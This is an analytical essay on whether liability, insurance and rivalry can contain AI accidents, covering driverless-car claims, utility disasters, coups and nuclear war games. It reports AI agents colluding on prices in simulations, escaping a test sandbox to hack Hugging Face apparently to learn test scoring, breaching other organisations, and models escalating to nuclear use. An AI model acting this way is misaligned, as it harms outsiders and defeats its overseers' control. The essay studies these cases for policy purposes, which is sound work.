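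Other runs put competing models at the same location. In one of them, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Human cartels often collapse this way, because each member gains by undercutting the rest. This mildly supports Hanson's view that rival AIs will remain rivals, although customers pay too much for as long as a cartel lasts. The tendency to collude also varies between models. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part.

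### The break-ins of 2026

The suppliers in those simulations were imaginary, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026), the agents were being tested on their hacking abilities and escaped the closed environment OpenAI had put them in.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published the following month, sets out this sequence. For four days, the public knew about the break-in but OpenAI did not know that it was responsible. Hanson's taxi firm notices a failure quickly because its own customers complain, but OpenAI had no customers to alert it in this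 way.

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

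These agents all belonged to one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether the AIs of rival firms would work together against people. Their cooperation is more troubling for a company that hopes its agents will expose one another's misconduct. About 500 of them stayed out of the attack, yet OpenAI didn't trace it until a week after it ended.

Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A harmful software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned about the earliest test at least three months after it took place. By late August, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose job includes testing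 whether AI systems are dangerous, had also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI.

In Quillette, Hanson expected companies to monitor and test their AIs in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the "damages and embarrassments" their AIs cause. Companies did test their AIs, but the OpenAI and Anthropic agents damaged other organisations during the tests. Testing reduces the risk from an AI only if the test is contained, and good containment may not be cheap.

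Private users can cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The harm was minor, but the victim had no dealings with the agent or its user.

The victims' financial losses are much harder to establish, as is whether anyone has compensated them. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits accusing OpenAI of contributing to deaths, mental distress and other harm through ChatGPT, but mentions no suit by Hugging Face or payment to it. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, which could lead to action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Hugging Face and the three organisations may also have reasons to settle quietly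 with companies they do business with. If they do, other firms will learn very little about what such an accident costs.

### Whether outsiders should have worried

Hanson's critics can point to Hugging Face as a clear counterexample to the premise that other people's failures are no special threat to outsiders. Hugging Face had not hired the agents and had no say in how OpenAI contained them. OpenAI's loss of control still affected Hugging Face, and did so before OpenAI knew about it.

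The best reply is that the harm was limited and OpenAI acted to correct it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and no one has reported a death or a ruined company. After tracing the agents, OpenAI moved to contain them and later paused some of its training. Human criminals regularly break into companies, and their victims often never learn who did it. A company hacked by OpenAI's agents is better off than one hacked by a criminal gang, because it knows where to find OpenAI, and OpenAI has the money to pay for the damage.

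This is a good argument about the size of the harm, but it gives no reason to doubt that outsiders suffer it. AI agents with internet access belong with the cars and planes that Hanson left to liability and insurance. The taxi scheduler and the disobedient chief executive are poor models for them, because in both examples the owner suffers most. Outsiders therefore have to rely on liability law much more often than Hanson's discussion of firms suggests.

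The limited damage doesn't show that the safeguards worked, either. If METR is right about their purpose, the agents were looking for information about a score. They had no evident interest in destroying Hugging Face's business, and nobody knows how much more harm the same access would have allowed. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at LawAI, argued in August that voluntary reports from AI companies had proven insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate. Supporters of liability have good reason to agree with her, because victims can't seek compensation from a company if they don't know it was responsible.

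### Human disasters that nobody could afford

Even if losing control of an AI is no worse than the failures of human-run firms, the firms responsible might not be able to pay for the harm or insure against it. Some of the worst industrial disasters happened under managers who still answered to their boards, in countries with working courts.

Hanson gives nuclear power as an example of a risk that bystanders mind less once the owner is liable and insured. Japan made nuclear plant operators liable without limit, even if they were not negligent, but required only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) of financial cover for a large plant. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The state paid even the ¥120 billion, because private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. By 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation alone at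 ¥7.9 trillion, more than 60 times the required cover, and the clean-up and decommissioning at well over ¥10 trillion more. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, survived because the government provided the money for compensation and took majority control.

In November 2018, a worn metal hook broke on an old transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest electricity company. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company filed for bankruptcy two months later, saying that it might owe more than $30 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018. It had about $1.4 billion in wildfire insurance for the year of the Camp Fire. The bankruptcy plan created a trust for the victims and funded half of it with the company's own shares, so their compensation depended partly on its share price. In July 2019, while the company was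 still in bankruptcy, California set up a fund of about $21 billion for future utility fires and had electricity customers contribute half.

In both cases, the law identified who had to pay, and people received far more than they would have without it. Liability still fell short because the companies had far too little money or insurance, a problem that could arise just as easily if an AI had been in charge of maintenance. Taxpayers and electricity customers became the insurers of last resort, although nobody had charged the companies a premium for that protection.

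Hanson could answer that people still use electricity and no one proposes to ban power lines because some start fires. That is a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't make the risk insurable. The fires are also a reason not to count much on learning from small accidents. Pacific Gas and Electric's equipment started more than 1,500 fires between mid-2014 and the end of 2017, most of them small, so the company and its regulator had plenty of chances to learn before the hook broke above Paradise.

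## Self-driving vehicles

Cars suit Hanson's argument better than power lines do, and probably better than anything else AI is likely to run. Americans had nearly 6 million police-reported crashes in 2022, according to Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. As Hanson pointed out, most crashes are small and local. Somebody almost always notices, and the number plate usually leads to an owner. Nearly every state has required drivers to carry liability insurance for decades, so insurers know how often people crash and what it costs, and can compare AI drivers with human ones. Power companies have no comparable record, because towns burn down too rarely to calculate a reliable rate.

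### The record so far

The evidence closest to Hanson's point about liability comes from insurance claims. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, December 2024) compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, using data from Swiss Re, which insures insurers. It counted claims that had led to a payment or probably would, as a rough sign that the car was at least partly to blame.

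Two other comparisons use crashes instead of claims. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo publishes the other comparison and keeps it updated.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
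| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Swiss Re claims data covering over 200 billion miles | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Waymo and Swiss Re |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund |
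| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death | Waymo |

The claims study has a very large baseline but few Waymo claims. According to Waymo's announcement, as quoted by Human Progress, its cars had nine property claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims where they would have had 26. Both injury claims were still open. With only two injury claims, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 72% to 99%. Even a 72% reduction would be valuable to an insurer. Newer cars explain little of the gap, since Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of model-year 2018 to 2021 cars. Good staff may explain some of it. Waymo's trained drivers had 45% fewer injury claims than the general baseline when they drove its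 cars by hand for 14.4 million miles, though that difference could have been chance.

The IIHS study matters mainly because it is independent, but it is a preprint and relies on a judgement about which crashes people would report. Its 95% confidence interval puts Waymo's crash rate at between 25% and 40% of the human rate. Almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which reduces the number of injuries without making the driving better. In Austin, Waymo did no better than human drivers, but it had only two crashes there, too few to support a firm conclusion.

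Estimates of the human crash rate depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets its cars use and adds an estimate for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, and don't adjust for unreported injuries. The two methods also count Waymo's own crashes differently, and find that its cars have 90% and 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, respectively. Both reductions are large, but an insurer who set premiums from the wrong human rate could be out by a factor of five.

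None of these studies covers enough miles to show much about deaths. The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash for about every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of matching its record of none. Over 271 million miles, they would average about six. If Waymo had three over that distance, the difference could easily be due to luck, and the company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

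These results also cover only one company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's early driverless service in San Francisco, and about 60 for its rival Cruise. Human taxi drivers had 15.5 in one dataset and 36.2 in another. Both companies had driven less than a million miles, but the gap between their crash rates is wide. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it can compare only types of crash, because calculating crash rates also requires mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, while others publish little or nothing. Outsiders can therefore tell that Waymo's AI driver is much safer than people, but they can't check most of the others.

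A low crash rate doesn't show who was careless in a crash, because a court judging negligence would ask what a sober and attentive driver would have done. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". The average matters to an insurer because it pays for everyone's crashes.

### Who pays when nobody is driving

When a careless driver harms someone, the victim claims from the driver's insurer. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, though the manufacturer may share the blame if its system was defective or if it misled the driver about what the system could do. In a fully driverless car, the passenger does not drive, so any fault lies with the company that built the system or the one that operates it. Waymo largely does both.

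The United Kingdom dealt with this shift by changing who pays first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its motor insurer must compensate the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives, and generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the car's driving. Parliament could pass the 2018 Act before any cars it applied to existed because the payment rule doesn't depend on how the software works.

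To see the difference, suppose a privately owned car is lawfully driving itself while its owner reads. A software fault makes it hit a cyclist, who loses $100,000. In Britain, her claim would go like this:

1. She claims from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but she doesn't have to find the fault in the software or prove that anyone was careless.
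2. The insurer pays her $100,000. If she had been riding without lights and was 20% to blame, it would pay $80,000.
3. The insurer claims the money back from the manufacturer under ordinary liability law. If it can't prove the fault, it bears the loss.

American law varies by state, but a disputed claim could easily go like this:

1. She claims from the owner's insurer, which refuses to pay because the owner did nothing careless.
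2. She sues the owner and the manufacturer. To win against the manufacturer she has to prove a defect, using data that the manufacturer holds and experts she has to pay.
3. A jury finds the manufacturer 33% responsible and the owner 67%, because he had ignored a warning light. In a state where each pays only its own share, they owe $33,000 and $67,000.
4. The owner has $30,000 of insurance, roughly what many states require, and no savings. She collects $63,000, less her lawyer's fee.

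A person hit by a Waymo taxi would face one company with plenty of money and a strong interest in settling. The American liability system works best where a single operator owns the fleet, and could work much worse once people buy their own self-driving cars.

The 33% in this example comes from Benavides v. Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. In August 2025, a Miami jury put their total losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and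 $23.1 million to Angulo, with another $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026), and dozens of similar cases are in progress. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed, so the courts have not finally decided what it owes, more than seven years after the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported on 9 November that Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness and denying any defect.

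The British Act would not have covered this crash, because Autopilot needs a driver to watch it. But McGee's insurer would have had to pay for the injuries, since compulsory motor insurance in Britain has no upper limit for injury claims. British law would probably have protected the victims better but put less pressure on Tesla. English courts rarely award punitive damages, and an insurer that has paid an $8,000 claim won't spend $50,000 on experts to prove a defect. It might recover more by combining many claims against one manufacturer, or it could raise premiums for that manufacturer's cars, making them harder to sell. Hanson's argument depends on both compensating bystanders and giving companies a reason to take care, and neither country has shown that it can reliably do both.

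### Faults that every car shares

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move. Because the cars ran the same software, they were almost certain to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers only might have. Waymo corrected the fault across its fleet within about a month.

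Waymo has sometimes acted on a problem before it caused an accident. In May 2026, it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. The Arizona news article *Data* found no crash of that kind in the federal reports for Phoenix. Waymo's fixes don't always work the first time, though. Austin's school district reported in 2025 that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after the company updated the cars. When the power failed across much of San Francisco that December, many Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked the streets because they sent remote staff confirmation requests faster than the staff could answer.

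A rare but serious fault could make a fleet's safety record misleading. Suppose 100,000 human drivers cause 100 serious injury claims a year. Driverless cars replace them and cause 20 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes 5,000 claims in one morning. Bad updates add an average of 50 claims a year, so the cars cause 70 a year on average and are 30% safer than the human drivers. In years without a bad update, however, the record will show them to be 80% safer, and there is a 90% chance that ten years of data will contain no bad update.

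The insurer would have a problem even if it knew the true average. At $1 million a claim, it would pay $20 million in an ordinary year and $5 billion after the faulty update. The losses from the update are correlated, meaning that one cause hits many policyholders at once. Collecting the right premium on average doesn't help if the insurer lacks the money to pay those claims when they come due.

A company can reduce this risk by sending an update to 1,000 cars first. If a fault shows up straight away, it causes 50 claims instead of 5,000, because the other cars never receive the update. This precaution fails if the fault appears only in rare weather or on a particular date, because every car may have the update by then.

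It also fails against a hacker, who can wait until he has access to the whole fleet. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, with a journalist inside who had agreed to the test. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had no AI driver, but any fleet that takes instructions over the internet has a similar weakness. Even the British payment rule might not cover a crash caused this way. The 2018 Act counts a car as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it, so if a hacker steered the car himself, the victim might have to rely on other insurance rules.

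No one has yet reported a mass-casualty failure of a driverless fleet. That is reassuring about Waymo's ordinary driving, but it is little evidence about the risk of an event that might happen once in a hundred years.

### Cruise and the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The driver fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

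Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They tried to play a video that showed it, but had connection problems. A law firm that Cruise later hired concluded that the staff had expected regulators to learn of the dragging from the video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part before the car moved again. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

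Hanson's claim that companies have good reason to prevent such failures fits this case well. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, far less than General Motors lost. Driverless cars also stay at the scene, and their sensors record what happened. The pedestrian could find the company that owned the driverless car, while the human driver who had hit her first got away. In a 2025 crash that *Data* describes, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo car and fell, and a passing human driver ran him over and fled.

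But the heaviest pressure on Cruise came from regulators, who could take its cars off the road before any court had ruled on damages because California required driverless companies to have permits. The case therefore supports Hanson's expectation that a company will suffer for its AI's mistakes, but it gives much weaker support for relying on liability and insurance alone. The recordings were useful to the public only if Cruise handed them over and explained them. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information about a self-driving car, which seems a sensible addition to any insurance requirement.

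### From cars to other AI agents

Parts of this system would transfer fairly easily. A legislature could make the insurer of an AI agent pay the victim first and dispute liability with the developer afterwards, so that a small business harmed by someone else's agent would not have to prove what was wrong with the model. It could also require the company running the agent to keep records and report accidents, as American regulators already do for driverless cars. Delivery robots and farm machinery are close enough to cars that most of the rules would need little change.

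The cyclist can identify the car that hit her by its number plate, but general AI agents have no equivalent. Hugging Face learned only several days after its break-in that the agents responsible were probably OpenAI's. A payment rule doesn't help a victim who doesn't know whose insurer to call. Agents that act online would need some form of registration, as vehicles have, and it would have to keep working even when an agent tries to get around its restrictions.

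AI agents also lack a standard unit of exposure like the mile. An insurer can divide a fleet's claims by the distance it has driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same city. For an AI agent it could count tasks, but booking a restaurant and reorganising a hospital's records are both single tasks, and no one has a century of claims against human assistants sorted by type of task. Insurers have a similar problem with self-driving cars that move somewhere new. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) deals with how far an insurer should trust a claims record when the cars start working in conditions it does not cover. Waymo chooses when to enter a new city or drive on a freeway, whereas a general agent may meet new conditions whenever a customer types a request.

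The damage a single self-driving car can do is limited by its weight, its speed and the number of people nearby. An AI agent with access to many computers has no such limit, and it can repeat a harmful action thousands of times before anyone notices the first. Car crashes are also hard to hide, which makes a car's accident record difficult to fake, but an AI agent that only seems trustworthy could have an excellent record with its insurer.

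## AI-run armies

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson compares losing an army to an AI with losing one in a coup. He trusts rival armies and governments' usual precautions, rather than courts or insurers, to limit the danger.

A government could lose control of its army through AI in three ways. An AI might seize control. A person might seize control using AIs that do exactly what he tells them. Or AI forces might pull the government into a war it did not want, even though no one had seized control. Hanson's comparison with coups fits some of these cases better than others.

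### How often people seize governments

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup attempt whenever soldiers or other insiders openly and illegally try to remove a country's leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of their data, lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The count of successes covers coups up to 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

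The usual precautions against coups work mainly by stopping plots before they become attempts, so the 50% success rate of attempts understates how well the precautions work. On average, a country could expect an attempt only about once every 25 years, and eleven countries account for almost a third of the total. Bolivia alone had 23. The success rate is also a poor guide to how an ordinary general would do if he tried. Plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, so they wait until they have some assurance of success, as *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out. An AI that feared none of these things might attempt a coup with a lower chance of success.

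Whether coups are becoming rarer depends on the period. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reports that attempts fell after the Cold War while the share that succeeded rose. In Africa, coups fell from about four a year between 1960 and 2000 to about two a year until 2019, according to TRT World's *1950 to 2023*. West and Central Africa then had nine attempts in roughly three years, ending with Niger's in July 2023. Powell and Thyne have since added another attempt in Niger, on 29 August 2026, and announced substantial revisions to the data, so all these totals may change.

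Hanson can fairly say that most governments control their armies most of the time. Whether they could control an AI-run army equally well depends on why human coup plotters fail.

### The people a plotter needs

A general can't take a capital by himself. He needs soldiers to drive the trucks and point the guns, and afterwards he needs officials to run the ministries and a central bank to pay everyone. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or warn the government.

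In March 1920, troops backing Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and the German government fled. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, workers went on a general strike, and he gave up within days. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal for soldiers to disobey the generals. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and this coup also collapsed within days.

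Suppose a plotter needs ten army units, and each has an 80% chance of going along with him. If they decide independently, he gets all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). In practice, officers watch one another, which is why plotters hurry to seize the broadcaster and announce that they have already won, but they still have to persuade a lot of people.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a plotter would no longer have to persuade soldiers and officials if machines could do their work. They worry about AIs built openly to obey one leader instead of the law, AIs that a few insiders have trained to have a secret loyalty, and a small group with exclusive use of AIs that are very good at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They add that the army wouldn't have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the other forces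 stayed out of the way.

If copies of one model control all ten units, they will probably share a loyalty, just as copied auditors share blind spots. If the model has an 80% chance of obeying a plotter, he has about an 80% chance of controlling all ten units. However, a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them in every unit, and a plotter couldn't sway it with promotions or threats of execution. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to build AIs that refuse such orders. An army of these AIs could be harder to turn against its government than any human army, so long as nobody could secretly retrain them.

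The biggest gap in Hanson's argument is the possibility of a coup by a person with obedient AIs. He asks whether anyone should fear an AI usurper more than a human one, but in this case the usurper is human and AI makes the coup more likely to succeed. Hanson also points out that firms and governments far more intelligent than any individual have taken over many roles without leaving people much worse off. But those organisations are made up of people, and their leaders have had to worry about whether those people would follow them.

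Hanson offers a deterrent that could apply to plotters with AIs. He wrote in Quillette that anyone who starts a violent grab for power should fear making it easier for someone else to overthrow them. This happened to Paul-Henri Damiba, who took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and lost it to another officer that September. But a ruler whose forces cannot change sides has much less reason to fear another coup.

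### An AI that takes power for itself

Hanson's comparison works better here, at least while armies depend on people. An AI that commanded human troops would face a worse version of the general's problem, since few soldiers would feel loyal to it. Even an AI with robot troops would need fuel, ammunition, repairs and electricity, which people could withhold, though perhaps too late to prevent serious damage.

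The dangers from human and AI usurpers are also connected. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for AIs with their own aims to take power instead. The plotter would have to trust the AIs, because most people would oppose the coup and he couldn't easily find anyone to check on them. A government that guards well against human plotters therefore also reduces the risk from AIs.

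An AI that seized power could be harder for neighbouring countries to deter than a military junta. Officers who seize power usually want to stay alive and rule a working country, so their neighbours can threaten things they value. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a rogue AI commander would value, or whether it would care about losing a capital city. It might be cautious, but rival armies can deter an opponent only if they can guess what it wants to avoid.

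### A war that the government did not want

An army can draw its government into a war without overthrowing it. In September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese, and began to conquer the region. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered this and tried to limit it, but the army kept going. China suffered far more than the Japanese government whose officers had disobeyed.

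This supports half of Hanson's claim. People did it without AI, so a runaway AI force need not be a new kind of danger. But it counts against the idea that another country's loss of control is no special threat to yours. Even ordinary coups concern foreign governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American policymakers, lists counterterrorism, the influence of Iran and Russia, and economic ties among the interests at stake.

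In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models handle such crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other side's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

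In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so an army that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

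Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seem to have found much more restraint. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models threatened nuclear force more often, between 8% and 22% of the time depending on the model.

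The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. At 9%, about 95% of games would. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how a small risk grows when a system repeatedly makes the same kind of choice.

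Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies, and it may not hold in other tests, since *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

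Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results can't show that the models are more dangerous than human leaders. The closest comparison is a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that experiment as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be.

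War games have other weaknesses as evidence. Payne's models were trying to win a game, and some of the scenarios told them that the opportunity might not come again, so their choices are hard to compare with those of real governments, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The scenarios in the benchmark were one-off questions that left out obvious choices such as consulting allies or asking for more information. In both studies the models played or advised the government itself, so neither tested whether an AI commander would disobey its government. The studies therefore provide evidence about bad advice and unwanted escalation, but hardly any about coups.

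Some of the faults may be easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tried two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier war game and found substantially less escalation. Hanson expects people to deal with AI problems this way, by finding concrete faults and fixing them, which works as long as they find the faults in a game rather than in a real war.

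### Why insurance does not reach armies

Insurers generally refuse to cover war in ordinary policies, because the losses are correlated. The usual wording also excludes civil war, rebellion and "military or usurped power", so it rules out losses from a coup. Shipowners and airlines can buy separate war cover, but the insurer can often cancel it at a few days' notice.

Insurers and their customers can disagree about whether a war exclusion covers an attack that falls short of war. In 2017, malware known as NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, and several refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. New Jersey courts sided with Merck because the exclusion did not clearly cover a cyberattack on a civilian company.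 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has since told its insurers to write clearer exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks. A company hit by another country's AI hackers may now find it harder to collect than Merck did, even if its policy has no exclusion for AI.

Suing the military is no easier. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. An American appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992 because the law doesn't allow such suits over combat. The United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families in a 1996 settlement with Iran, without admitting liability. Families can get something when a government chooses to pay, but neither the ruling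 nor the settlement would have made a weapons company spend more on safety.

Foreign courts can rarely help, because states are generally immune from being sued there over what their armed forces do. In 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Nobody disputed that the crimes had happened or that Germany could afford to pay.

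Countries sometimes pay for the damage they cause in wars. Iraq paid $52.4 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, finishing in 2022, but it had lost the war and the United Nations took the money from its oil revenue. If Iraq had kept Kuwait, nobody could have collected the money, and nobody could collect from an AI-run army that won.

None of this refutes Hanson, who called insurance a sufficient answer only for cars and planes. But it means that armies have no safeguard beyond rivalry and oversight, and if those fail, nobody compensates the victims. A government that deploys a badly tested AI in its army doesn't face the higher premiums or lawsuit that a taxi company could expect.

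### Rivalry against oversight

Rival armies of roughly equal strength are good at preventing conquest, and they would probably help contain an AI-run army that attacked its neighbours. They do much less to protect people from a coup in their own country. After the 2023 coup in Niger, the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to send troops to restore the president, but never sent them. Rivals can also make a crisis worse. Both sides were armed throughout Payne's games, and they usually answered each other's nuclear moves by escalating or holding firm.

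Governments control their armies partly by making coups harder to organize. They rotate officers, keep several forces under separate commands, and require commanders to get permission before moving troops near the capital. They could take similar precautions with AI by buying from several suppliers, splitting the authority to change a model's instructions, and requiring a person to approve each attack. All these precautions make an army slower or harder to coordinate, which is a disadvantage against a rival that has fewer of them.

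Hanson treats competition between armies and each government's control over its own army as compatible protections. With AI they may conflict, because a government that fears losing to a faster opponent has a reason to remove the people whose refusal to take part makes coups difficult. Governments have always had to balance obedience against fighting strength. Hanson could reasonably answer that most have managed it, but they did so with human soldiers, whose loyalties they had some experience of judging.

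Rivals can ease this pressure by agreeing to keep the same precautions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel are not on their list. The promises cover the decision to launch, but not the advice a leader receives beforehand or the drones and conventional forces that might start a crisis.

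## How liability after an accident works and where it falls short

Courts can hear claims against an AI company, though they rarely can against an army. Hanson's case for relaxing about AI accidents depends on the threat of such claims making companies careful. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has studied since about 1980 when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to ensure care.

### Care and activity

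In Shavell's basic model, someone who might cause an accident spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as he spends more, and an accident does harm h. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and the best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. Beyond that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

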